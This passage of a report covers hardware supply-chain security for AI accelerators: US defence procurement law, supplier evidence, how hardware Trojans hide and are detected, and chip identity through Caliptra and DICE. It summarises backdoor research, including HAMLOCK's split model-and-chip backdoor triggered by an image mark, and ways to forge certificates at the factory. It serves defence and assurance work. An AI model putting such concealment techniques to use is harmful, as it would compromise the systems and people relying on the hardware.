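The accreditation rule covers only chips that companies design, make or tailor for DoD, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary GPU. According to Coleman, DoD's work on quantifiable assurance also left out off-the-shelf chips, even though they make up the vast majority of chips in its systems. However, under DoD's 2024 instruction, programmes are to test commodity hardware for vulnerabilities.

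Extending accreditation to the plants that make accelerators would be difficult. Officials told the DoD OIG that no state-of-the-art plant was accredited, partly because such a plant needs engineers so specialised that it has to recruit them worldwide. A plant that turned most of them away would struggle to compete. Leading plants are also highly automated, so the panel expected controls on people there to be expensive and add little. The department buys too few chips to support a plant of its own. In August 2023 it had no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometres.

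Some manufacturing has since moved to the United States. In 2024 the department awarded Intel $3 billion to supply it with state-of-the-art chips under a programme called Secure Enclave. In October 2025 NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made at TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona.

Advanced packaging has moved more slowly. The first wafers made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, and Amkor, a packaging contractor building a large plant near Phoenix, did not expect to start production there until early 2028. Much of the high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea.

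An accelerator with an American-made processor die may therefore cross the Pacific twice before it reaches an American data centre. The move brings wafer manufacture, which the panel considers relatively safe, to the United States but leaves packaging, which it considers risky, abroad. Domestic production has other advantages, such as protecting supply if there is a war over Taiwan. But a plant's location is not evidence that its chips are unaltered, and a plant in Arizona has to earn accreditation like any other.

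### What the law requires

Four provisions of the annual US defence acts bear on these purchases. The last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Provision | Main requirement | Dates | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224, act for 2020 | The department must set security standards for the chips it buys, and buy only what meets them | Standards due 1 January 2021; purchases covered from 1 January 2023 | Binds the department, but no final standards appear to be public |
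| Section 5949, act for 2023 | Federal agencies must not buy electronics containing chips from certain Chinese companies | Ban starts 23 December 2027 | Proposed rule published February 2026; no final rule appears to have followed |
| Section 1512, act for 2026 | The department must adopt a security policy for its AI systems | Policy due 16 June 2026; report to Congress due 31 August 2026 | Binds the department; creates no direct duty for contractors |
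| Section 1513, act for 2026 | The department must write an AI security framework and then put it into contracts | Progress report due 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework or contract rules | Contractors await the framework and the rules |

For now, buyers rely mostly on older rules. Contracts for custom chips can require accredited suppliers. Blessing notes that defence procurement rules on detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts took effect in 2014. Since 2019, federal rules have required contractors to report suspected counterfeits to a database that government and industry share.

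**Section 224** has the broadest written scope of the four, because it covers off-the-shelf chips as well as custom ones. But in August 2023, seven months after the purchasing requirement began, Coleman's panel found that no standard for microelectronics assurance existed. The department's 2025 instruction on trusted chips does not cite section 224. A buyer should ask any supplier that claims to comply with section 224 which standard it means.

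**Section 5949** names three Chinese chipmakers: SMIC, which makes processors and other logic chips for many customers, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The US government can add other companies with ties to the governments of China and a few other countries. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a proposal from the body that writes federal purchasing rules, sets out what contractors would have to do:

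- Before bidding, a company makes a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips in its products. It can use public information and supply-chain research tools, and has to ask its suppliers if these don't settle the matter.
- It certifies that it isn't offering any banned chips, or discloses what it knows about them so that the agency can consider an exception or a waiver.
- After winning the contract, it reports any banned chip within 72 hours of identifying it. The act would have allowed up to 60 days.
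- It puts the same clause into all its subcontracts for electronic products and services.

The rule would apply to very small purchases, off-the-shelf products and commercial IT services, so a cloud company renting accelerators to a federal agency would probably have to comply. Agencies could keep equipment they already own and continue buying spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028, and agency heads could grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The act protects companies from civil liability when they report banned chips in products that someone else made. The FAR Council estimates that the rule would cost companies and the government $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year.

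Most leading accelerators would probably pass. For example, none of the three named companies is among NVIDIA's main foundries or memory suppliers. The rest of the server needs more attention because its storage drives, ordinary memory and many small controllers could each come from a banned maker. Country of origin was also the only item that companies in the department's pilot did not routinely record.

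The ban depends on who made a chip and doesn't require anyone to examine it, so it would exclude a harmless CXMT memory chip but admit a TSMC processor containing a Trojan. It can't replace inspection, though it may usefully reduce the number of suppliers that a hostile government can pressure.

Sections 1512 and 1513 deal with AI systems directly. The policy under section 1512 must cover supply-chain attacks and model tampering, according to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). Section 1513 calls for a framework that covers counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems, which should get protection similar to that of national security systems.

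It is unclear how much hardware section 1513 covers. Its definition of AI technology, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), includes "all associated components" of a system, but the examples it lists are source code, model weights, algorithms, data and evaluation software. A regulator could reasonably read "components" to include accelerators, especially since the framework has to address counterfeit parts. The contract rules will need to specify which hardware is covered.

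Those rules may take a long time. *CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell, compares them with the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which also began with a provision in a defence act and took years to finish. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June deadline for the progress report had passed. Neither that report nor the August report under section 1512 appears to be public, though the department may have sent them to Congress privately.

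### Evidence to request from suppliers

A contractor can ask for five kinds of evidence now and write the requests into its contracts. If it waits for final rules, it may find that its suppliers never kept the records it needs. A small customer won't get NVIDIA's process data, but a server maker should be able to answer questions about its own boards and deliveries.

Origin records should name the company and plant that made each chip, and the plant that packaged it. An "Assembled in the USA" label on a server gives none of this information. The records should include the small controllers and memory chips on every board, because those are the parts most likely to be banned or counterfeit.

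**Custody records** should list everyone who held the equipment, with dates, serial numbers and the numbers of any tamper-evident seals. The buyer should ask about unexplained gaps. A buyer ordering custom chips can also ask how many the plant made, scrapped and shipped, since missing chips could reappear on the grey market. People can falsify these records, so the buyer should compare them with independent sources such as freight documents.

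**Component lists** should cover the accelerator, its board and the rest of the server, including part numbers and firmware versions. Buyers can use them to find affected machines quickly when a part proves unsafe, and technicians can check delivered hardware against them. A company designing its own accelerator also needs a list of purchased design blocks. Before signing the licences, it should secure the right to have outsiders review those blocks.

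Independent review results are much more useful than a certificate alone. Buyers should ask who did the review, who paid for it, which version the reviewers examined, what they left out and which problems remain open. A firmware review commissioned by a cloud operator provides different evidence from a set of images of the silicon. Buyers should also check which services a supplier's DMEA accreditation covers, because a supplier accredited for packaging may not be accredited for testing. DMEA publishes a list of accredited suppliers that buyers can use to check a claim.

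**Notice of changes** keeps the other four kinds of evidence up to date. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before it changes a plant, subcontractor, component or firmware version, and should let the buyer review or refuse the change first. Suppliers will want exceptions for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if they report those fixes promptly. The buyer should also set a deadline, in hours, for the supplier to report any banned or counterfeit parts it discovers. Under the proposed federal rule, a contractor's 72-hour deadline starts when the contractor identifies the chip, so a supplier's delay might not put the contractor in breach, but it would keep the part in service for longer.

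## Testing the design and the finished silicon for hidden changes

Supplier records help a buyer work out who had the chance to alter a chip, but engineers have to examine the design or the silicon to learn whether anyone did. They can search the design files before manufacture, measure how finished chips behave, or take some apart and photograph them under an electron microscope. Each method finds some hardware Trojans, but researchers have designed others that would probably evade it.

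### How a Trojan stays hidden

A typical Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does damage such as leaking a key or giving an ordinary program full control of the processor. Simpler Trojans have no trigger and are always active.

Ordinary functional testing is almost useless against a Trojan with a well-chosen trigger. If the Trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers every second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. Testing would take far longer if the trigger required several numbers in a particular order.

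Factory-test software generates tests meant to exercise each gate in the design. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) pointed out that the gates of a Trojan added later aren't in that design, so the software generates no tests for them.

Becker and colleagues' dopant-level Trojan changed only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give transistors their electrical properties. It added no gates and left all the wiring as it was. One of their targets was a random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator still produced 128-bit numbers that looked random, but an attacker who knew about the change had far fewer possibilities to try when guessing them. It passed both its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests for randomness.

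Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, hid a Trojan in a chip's analog behaviour. Digital design software treats every signal as a 0 or a 1, but their circuit collects a little electric charge each time a chosen signal switches. In normal use the charge leaks away. A program that switches the signal rapidly builds up enough charge for the circuit to give it the processor's highest privileges. The team had a 65-nanometre chip manufactured, and the Trojan took up less than 0.08% of its area. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off.

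Yang and colleagues argue that a dopant Trojan is very hard to see but can only modify existing circuits. This makes it hard to add a sophisticated trigger, so functional tests are more likely to expose the Trojan. The random-number generator is an exception, because testers have no correct answer to compare its output with. A2 has an excellent trigger, but it adds parts that might be visible under a microscope.

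A third form of concealment, specific to AI, splits an attack between a model and the accelerator that runs it. In *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), the attacker first adjusts the model so that up to three of its artificial neurons respond unusually strongly to a mark in an image, such as a small red square. The model still classifies the marked image correctly, so a scan of the model finds nothing wrong. A Trojan in the accelerator detects the strong response and changes the answer. The attack worked every time on three standard sets of test images, and the extra circuitry added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

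Amgain and colleagues call HAMLOCK's hardware part undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests and only argued that such tests would fail. They also exclude GPUs and concentrate on specialised chips for small devices. A data-centre GPU would probably be a harder target, because software decides which circuit handles which neuron and can change this from one run to the next. A lab that loads its own models has a further advantage, since HAMLOCK requires changes to the model as well as the chip. However, *Evil from Within* (2023) describes an accelerator Trojan that leaves the model outside the chip unchanged.

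### What each test needs

A tester has to compare the chip with something, and for most tests the buyer doesn't hold the necessary data.

| Test | What the tester needs | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal checks | Source code or netlist, including purchased blocks | The designer, although block vendors may withhold theirs |
| Electrical and side-channel comparison | A chip known to be clean, or a very accurate simulation | Possibly the designer; a buyer can only compare its own chips with one another |
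| Measurements during fabrication | Process records and wafer measurements | The foundry |
| Imaging | The layout, or at least the type and position of every logic cell | The designer and the foundry |

A buyer with enough money could try to check a chip without the original design by taking it apart and reconstructing its netlist. *Evil from Within* considers this infeasible in practice because the investigator would still have to recognise a Trojan in an unfamiliar circuit. Governments might have the resources for one such investigation.

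### Checking the design before manufacture

Reviewers can search the source code for logic that serves no purpose in the specification, and simulate the design. Like tests of finished chips, a simulation only shows what happens on the inputs that somebody tried. But a simulation also lets reviewers see every gate in the netlist, including any that belong to a Trojan, so they can investigate circuitry that their tests never activate.

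Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. For example, reviewers might prove that no user program can change the setting that controls its own privileges. This would rule out digital Trojans that let a program do so, however rare their triggers. The proof covers only the properties that reviewers thought to specify, and it does not cover analog effects or changes that the foundry makes later.

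*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes formal verification as labour-intensive and difficult to apply to complex hardware, but suggests that progress in AI could make it cheaper. Because the paper is about rival states checking each other's accelerators, it also considers the possibility that the designer is dishonest. Inspectors would then have to establish that the source code has no back doors, that the layout matches the code, and that the silicon matches the layout.

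Checking that the layout matches the code is laborious. Inspectors could run the design software again and compare the results, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and running it on a single modern design can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They could instead work backwards from the layout to a netlist, as chip companies already do when they investigate faults or suspected patent infringement.

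AI systems have started to do some of the reviewing. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow of language models to examine NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA. They focused on the module that receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The language models listed what needed protection, described how an attacker might proceed and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests. It forwarded 30 to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the remaining one went to an unused address.

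The module therefore lacks an access check of its own. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on the rest of the chip, which may block untrusted senders before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues don't claim that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable, and they didn't find a Trojan or produce a formal proof.

The case study is more useful for showing that AI can do much of the slow preparatory work. But a missing permission check is easier to look for than a Trojan, because the reviewer knows in advance what to look for. Outsiders could do this review only because NVIDIA had published the code. NVIDIA hasn't published the equivalent code for its data-centre GPUs, so their buyers have to rely on reviews by NVIDIA or by someone it has chosen.

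Designers can also make a layout harder to alter, for instance by leaving less empty space for extra circuitry. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) reports on a competition between teams that inserted Trojans into layouts and teams that tried to stop them, and concludes that better defences are urgently needed.

### Comparing chips electrically

A side channel is a physical trace of a chip's activity, such as its power use, timing, heat or electromagnetic radiation. Extra circuitry should change these traces slightly. Testers run the same program on a suspect chip and a "golden chip", which they know is clean, and look for differences that normal manufacturing variation can't explain.

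The method works best on large Trojans. According to Becker and colleagues, it can typically detect a Trojan only if the whole design is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the Trojan. NVIDIA's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. A Trojan with just under 8 million transistors, one ten-thousandth of that, could be very elaborate and still escape detection. Testers can improve their chances by exercising one part of the chip at a time, but small Trojans are still hard to detect. Yang and colleagues estimated from simulations that A2's trigger uses at most about half a microwatt, while their measurements of the processor's power varied by up to three microwatts in either direction.

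Golden chips are also hard to obtain. The standard way to confirm that a chip is clean is to take it apart, which destroys it. Testers therefore have to assume that an intact chip from the same batch matches the one they took apart.

A buyer can avoid this problem by comparing its chips with one another to find outliers. This can work if an attacker altered only a few of them. If the foundry used an altered mask, every chip in the batch has the same Trojan, so the comparison won't reveal it.

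*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to images of the magnetic field above a chip. A microscope with a diamond sensor can take these images without damaging the chip, so laboratories could examine far more chips than they could afford to destroy.

Another option is to build a detector into the chip. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for analog Trojans like A2. Becker and colleagues had already pointed out that a dishonest foundry can alter built-in detectors too.

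### Measurements during fabrication

Foundries measure wafers throughout production to catch defects, and the same data might reveal tampering. Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (*Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, 2026) discussed the problem at a NIST event in January 2026, where Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a non-destructive method based on these measurements. Quantifiable assurance uses factory records in a similar way.

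Measuring chips during production, rather than after they are finished, lets engineers examine a layer before the next one covers it. But no detection rates for IBM's method appear to be public. The foundry also produces the evidence, so the method should work better against one dishonest engineer than against a foundry whose management is involved in the tampering. A customer could reduce this risk by stationing its own inspectors at the plant, if the foundry agreed.

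At the same event, engineers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do this alone. This is notable because both companies design some of their own accelerators and buy in enormous quantities.

### Photographing the silicon

Imaging is the most direct test because it compares the manufactured circuit with its design and doesn't depend on activating the Trojan. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is still the best public evidence of how well imaging works. It used four chips from successive process generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres).

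Most digital chips consist largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation such as AND or NOT. Filler cells, which perform no logic, occupy the gaps. One of the researchers had designed the four chips earlier, so the group had both the chips and the layouts. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each layout, so that each chip, compared with its layout, appeared to contain four added cells and six replaced ones. A "blue team" had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

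The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers, which contain the cells. Software aligned the images with the layout and cropped an image of each cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias (tiny vertical connections, visible as bright dots) where the layout showed only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same type on the same chip, so the team didn't need a golden chip. A designer who wanted an outside inspection could supply a reduced layout that leaves out much of the confidential detail.

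| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
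| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Analysis time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

In total, the blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's statement about the study. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, specialised microscopes and better software to improve the results.

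These results are good overall, but the weakest, at 28 nanometres, is the most relevant because that process is the closest of the four to those used for accelerators today. The team missed three of the six replaced cells there, a sample so small that the result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The red team also chose its replacements at random, whereas a real attacker would pick cells that look alike.

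In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) returned to the same images to find out how much such an attacker could gain. They first improved the detection method by combining up to 50 examples of each cell type into one clean pattern of vias. The improved method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nanometres because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

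They then searched for cells that look the same but have different functions. They found five pairs with identical via patterns at 28 nanometres, one at 90 and one at 40. The 65-nanometre library had no identical pairs, but some came very close. Most of the lookalikes have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that reverses it. Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't reliably distinguish them, because their vias are in the same places.

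Dorschel and colleagues prepared layouts of a small open-source processor in which swapping two or three cells disabled the checks on a program's privileges. They didn't manufacture the chips. Their Trojan has no trigger, so anyone testing whether the processor refuses a forbidden operation would notice it. A Trojan with a trigger would need many more swaps.

Techniques that make dopants visible under an electron microscope could distinguish some of the lookalikes and might also reveal dopant-level Trojans, but using them across a whole die would be expensive and difficult. Avoiding cells that have a lookalike is much cheaper, and leaves an attacker nothing in the design to swap unnoticed. At 28 nanometres, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. Google could ask for this in its next TPU, but someone buying finished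 GPUs can only ask whether the designer has done it.

### From test chips to AI accelerators

None of these imaging results comes from a chip below 28 nanometres, and Blackwell is in the 4-nanometre class. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink. On their scale, where 1 means identical, different cells had an average similarity of 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries. The prediction is plausible but rests on a single 28-nanometre library. They also mention another group that found no identical via patterns in a 55-nanometre library, so the choice of library matters as well as feature size.

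Size is a more certain problem. An H100 die covers 814 square millimetres, almost 850 times the area that Puschner's group examined at 28 nanometres. At the group's speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph the cell layer of a single H100, and the chip's smaller features would need finer images. Inspectors would also have more false alarms to look into, about 245,000 for every billion cells at the original 28-nanometre rate.

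Photographs of the cell layer also can't show every change to the wiring above it. Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest speeding up a full inspection by taking many copies of the chip and stripping each one down to a different layer. Laboratories could then photograph all the layers at the same time, though they would need more microscopes and destroy more chips. Because this approach assumes that the copies are identical, it suits a search for a Trojan in the masks but could easily miss one that the attacker put into only a few chips.

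Inspection is also harder for chips made with some of the newest manufacturing processes, which put power wiring on the back of the die. Puschner's group had only silicon to remove there, but an inspector of these chips would first have to get through the wiring without damaging the cells.

An accelerator's package also contains high-bandwidth memory, which adds more dies to inspect. The memory consists of several stacks, each with a logic die at the bottom and many memory dies above it. A laboratory would have to separate the dies, photograph their circuits and compare the images with the memory maker's layouts, which the accelerator's designer may not have. Puschner's method could in principle work on the standard cells in the logic die, but it doesn't suit the memory arrays, which aren't made of standard cells. There appears to be no comparable public study of a complete accelerator package.

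X-ray imaging can show the inside of a package without destroying it, and may reveal an extra or missing die. A substitute die of the same size and shape would be much harder to spot. Dorschel and colleagues say that non-destructive X-ray images detailed enough to show a chip's circuits have so far required a synchrotron, a huge machine that few laboratories have. Infrared imaging needs less equipment but shows less detail.

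Inspectors can make the task manageable by concentrating on the root of trust and the circuits that protect keys, as Baker and colleagues suggest. If these occupied one square millimetre, photographing their cell layer at the 2023 speed would take about 37 hours. A clean result would make the chip's reports about itself more believable, but it wouldn't rule out a Trojan elsewhere on the die that corrupts calculations or leaks model weights. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the security block controls the rest of the chip.

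### How many chips to inspect

Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can inspect only a sample. Let p be the share of chips that an attacker altered, and d the chance that an inspection finds the Trojan in an altered chip. Inspecting one randomly chosen chip then finds the Trojan with probability pd, and inspecting n chips misses it with probability of about (1 − pd)^n.

If the attacker altered 1% of the chips and each inspection has a 90% chance of detecting an alteration, pd is 0.009. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, the buyer must inspect 332 chips, the smallest n for which 0.991^n is no more than 0.05. The table gives the number for other cases.

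| Share of chips altered | Sample needed at 90% detection | Sample needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 32 | 59 |
| 1% | 332 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 3,328 | 5,990 |

A clean sample means that if at least 1% of the chips had this kind of Trojan, the inspection would probably have found one. It doesn't mean that the delivery has a 95% chance of being clean. Rarer alterations can easily escape detection. If a delivery of 10,000 accelerators contains a single altered chip, a sample of 332 has a 3.3% chance of including it, and the inspection has about a 3% chance of finding the Trojan.

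Which row applies depends on the attack. A Trojan on the only set of masks affects every chip, so a very small sample is enough if the inspection can detect it. But a foundry can make a second mask and use it for only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* gives the example of smart cards for logging in to a bank, where a criminal could profit from altering only a few cards, with less risk of discovery. A worker who swaps a die at the packaging plant may alter only one accelerator. Sampling is nearly useless against that attack, so the buyer has to rely on chip identities, custody records and checks on each machine.

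The formula also assumes that the inspection misses altered chips independently, as it would if specks of dust caused the misses. But if a swapped cell looks like the original, the inspection will miss the same swap in every chip. Suppose a method always finds 90% of the possible Trojans and never finds the other 10%. For a Trojan picked at random from all of them, inspecting 332 chips would leave a 13% chance of missing it, and inspecting more could not bring this below 10%. An attacker who knew the method would choose one of the Trojans it never finds and would always avoid detection.

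The buyer should choose the sample at random after delivery, since a dishonest supplier could otherwise provide clean chips for inspection. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, destroying 332 accelerators would cost about $10 million. A large AI lab could afford this, as it is a third of one percent of the price of 100,000 accelerators. Microscope time is a bigger obstacle. At the 2023 speed, photographing the cell layer of 332 H100s would take one machine more than a thousand years. Photographing one square millimetre of each would take it about 17 months, which a laboratory with several microscopes could manage.

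Customers could also share this cost, because the foundry uses the same masks to make chips for many of them. The designer or an independent laboratory could image a few chips from each set of masks, while buyers compare electrical measurements of the chips they receive to find any that differ from the rest. Buyers would need to know which masks produced their chips, and a foundry with a secret second set could lie about this.

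## Giving each chip an identity and recording what it boots

Imaging destroys the chips it examines, so a buyer needs another way to check the ones that go into service. Anyone can copy a serial number, but a chip can instead hold a secret number that never leaves it and derive signing keys from that number. If the manufacturer has certified the matching public key, a valid signature shows that the signer has the secret from one of the manufacturer's chips. Engineers can also make the keys depend on the firmware, so that the signature shows which firmware the chip started.

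### Where the secret comes from

The manufacturer can burn a random number into the chip's fuses. Fuses keep their contents without power, but they are physical structures, so someone with the right laboratory equipment may be able to read them.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives the secret from tiny, accidental differences between circuits made to the same design, so the chip doesn't have to store it. One common type uses the chip's ordinary memory, where each cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, before any software writes to it. Slight mismatches between the cell's transistors determine which. Most cells settle the same way every time, but the pattern differs from chip to chip. Heat and age flip a few cells, so the chip repairs the pattern with error-correction data recorded at the factory, then hashes the result to get the secret.

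A thief who opens an unpowered chip that uses a PUF finds no stored secret, although the secret does exist while the chip is running. The manufacturer still has to certify the public key derived from that secret, so a PUF doesn't remove the need to trust the factory.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, now maintains it and publishes its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). Caliptra stores a 512-bit secret in fuses, in scrambled form. When the chip starts from cold, its hardware unscrambles the secret, uses it to derive the first identity and immediately clears the secret, so software can never read it.

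The scrambling key is part of the circuit design, so it is the same in every chip of that type. An attacker could find it by cutting up one chip, and the loss would go unnoticed. Under the specification, manufacturers should therefore assume that such a shared key will be worthless within "a number of quarters". The specification relies more on shielding the fuses so that reading them ruins the chip. The attacker would then have to get a counterfeit containing the stolen secret into the supply chain, which is much harder than copying the secret and putting the original chip back.

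The version 2.1 draft of CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* allows three ways of creating the secret. The chip can use its own random-number generator, an outside machine can supply the number, or the chip can combine the two. Combining them is safest if the factory can't read the result, because a factory that records its own number still lacks the chip's, and a Trojan that weakens the chip's generator doesn't reveal the factory's number.

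### From secret to certificate

The specification describes provisioning roughly as follows:

1. The factory burns identification data into the fuses, along with the secret.
2. Factory equipment puts the chip into its manufacturing state and asks it for a certificate request.
3. The chip's permanent code derives a key pair from the secret. It produces a request that contains the public key.
4. The equipment passes the request to the manufacturer's certificate authority, which keeps its own signing key in a tamper-resistant machine.
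5. The authority signs a certificate for the chip's public key. The certificate expires on 31 December 9999, so the chip keeps this identity for life.

The fourth step is the easiest to abuse. The authority receives a public key and evidence that the sender has the matching private key, but not proof that the private key is inside a chip. An attacker who controls the factory's equipment could generate a key pair on a laptop and request a certificate for it instead, and the authority would certify the laptop as a genuine accelerator. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that version 1.0 doesn't prevent this by itself. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the requests, although manufacturers still have to secure the equipment that handles them.

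A dishonest site could also burn the same secret into several chips. The authority might not notice, because the copies have the same key pair and can share one certificate. To detect the copies, the owner of the machines would have to keep a register of identities and notice when one appeared in two places.

A site that supplies the secrets, or can unscramble the fuses, can also keep copies. The specification leaves factory security to the manufacturer. A buyer should ask who runs the provisioning equipment, whether the chips generate their own secrets, and whether anyone compares the number of certificates with the number of working chips. Extra certificates could belong to laptops or to chips that the designer never authorised.

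### Adding a secret after delivery

Caliptra lets a buyer add a secret to the chip, but not replace the factory's. The chip has two 16-byte slots for added secrets, made of fuses that the owner can burn once. The chip should mix the value the owner supplies with output from its own random-number generator. After the next restart, it derives a new owner identity from both the factory secret and the added one, so someone who stole only the factory secret can't calculate that identity.

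During enrolment, the chip signs its new identity with its factory key, so a thief with the factory secret could sign a forged owner identity and present it over the network while the owner is registering the machine. CHIPS Alliance therefore warns owners not to rely on the factory signature alone, and expects them to program the new identity's secret in a "clean room environment". For example, a technician might connect directly to the server in a controlled room before it joins the network. Once the owner has registered the new identity, the owner should reject any other identity that the factory key signs for the same chip.

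This protects against theft before delivery, but not against someone reading the fuses later, for instance while the server is away for repair. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking owner identities, so owners should keep their own list of the identities they accept.

### How DICE ties keys to firmware

So far the keys identify only the chip. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, makes them depend on the firmware as well. Each stage of the start-up hashes the code of the next stage and combines that hash with its own secret:

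S₍ₙ₊₁₎ = HMAC(Sₙ, H(C₍ₙ₊₁₎))

Here Sₙ is the current stage's secret, C₍ₙ₊₁₎ is the next stage's code, and H is a hash function. HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret with other data so that nobody can calculate the output without the secret, or work backwards from the output to the secret.

The next stage's key pair comes from S₍ₙ₊₁₎. The current stage signs a certificate for the new public key that includes the code's hash. It then passes S₍ₙ₊₁₎ to the next stage, but not Sₙ.

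Suppose one byte of the firmware changes. Its hash changes completely, and so do the secret and the key pair derived from it. Every later stage gets new keys too, because each depends on the secret before it. In Caliptra, which has two firmware stages of its own, the effects are:

| What changes | Factory key (IDevID) | Owner key (LDevID) | First firmware's key | Runtime firmware's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
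| One byte of the runtime firmware | Same | Same | Same | New |
| One byte of the first firmware | Same | Same | New | New |
| The owner adds a secret | Same | New | New | New |

Altered runtime firmware can't pass as the approved version. It can't derive the approved version's key without the previous stage's secret, which it never receives, and it can't edit the hash in its own certificate because the previous stage signed that certificate. Caliptra wouldn't run the altered code anyway unless the attacker could also sign it, so DICE is most useful against code with a valid signature, such as an old version with a known flaw or one signed with a stolen key.

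It also helps a manufacturer recover from a flaw. An attacker who breaks into one version of the runtime firmware may steal its secret, but cannot use it to calculate the corrected version's keys. This works only if the flaw is in a late stage, because someone who controls the first firmware can calculate the runtime secret for any version and sign false certificates. Designers therefore try to keep the early stages small and simple.

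Like any record of start-up, DICE doesn't detect later break-ins or changes to the circuitry.

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor for data centres, uses such a chain. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the factory installs one certificate in write-protected memory, and the device generates two more each time it starts. The first contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable code it runs. The second contains a hash of the runtime firmware, and the device signs its measurements with the private key for that certificate.

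### Caliptra's start-up and recovery

Caliptra is a small block that designers put inside a chip. It includes its own processor and, according to the specification, occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, or roughly 0.03% of the area of an H100 die. It can start and produce its chain of certificates in under 200 milliseconds.

Version 2.0 added a "subsystem mode", in which Caliptra controls the start-up of the whole chip:

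1. Caliptra and a companion microcontroller are among the first processors to start, running permanent code.
2. The server's baseboard management controller (BMC), or a similar component, sends Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra checks the signatures, measures the firmware and runs it.
3. The BMC sends a signed list of the firmware that the rest of the chip may load. Caliptra checks and measures the list.
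4. The BMC sends the companion microcontroller's firmware. Caliptra compares its hash with the list before letting it run.
5. The microcontroller fetches the remaining firmware and asks Caliptra to approve each piece.

This arrangement also lets the BMC send a good copy of the firmware if an accelerator's stored copy becomes corrupt, without anyone removing the board. The BMC can't forge firmware because Caliptra checks the signatures. A hijacked BMC could still send nothing, which would leave the accelerator unusable, or send an old version that the manufacturer once signed.

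Caliptra blocks old firmware by comparing the firmware's security version number with a minimum recorded in fuses. Raising the minimum burns more fuses, and the specification requires room for only 64 steps, so manufacturers have to save these increases for serious flaws. They can also disable the check and leave it to another part of the server. Caliptra includes that setting in its measurements, so a verifier can tell whether the check is disabled.

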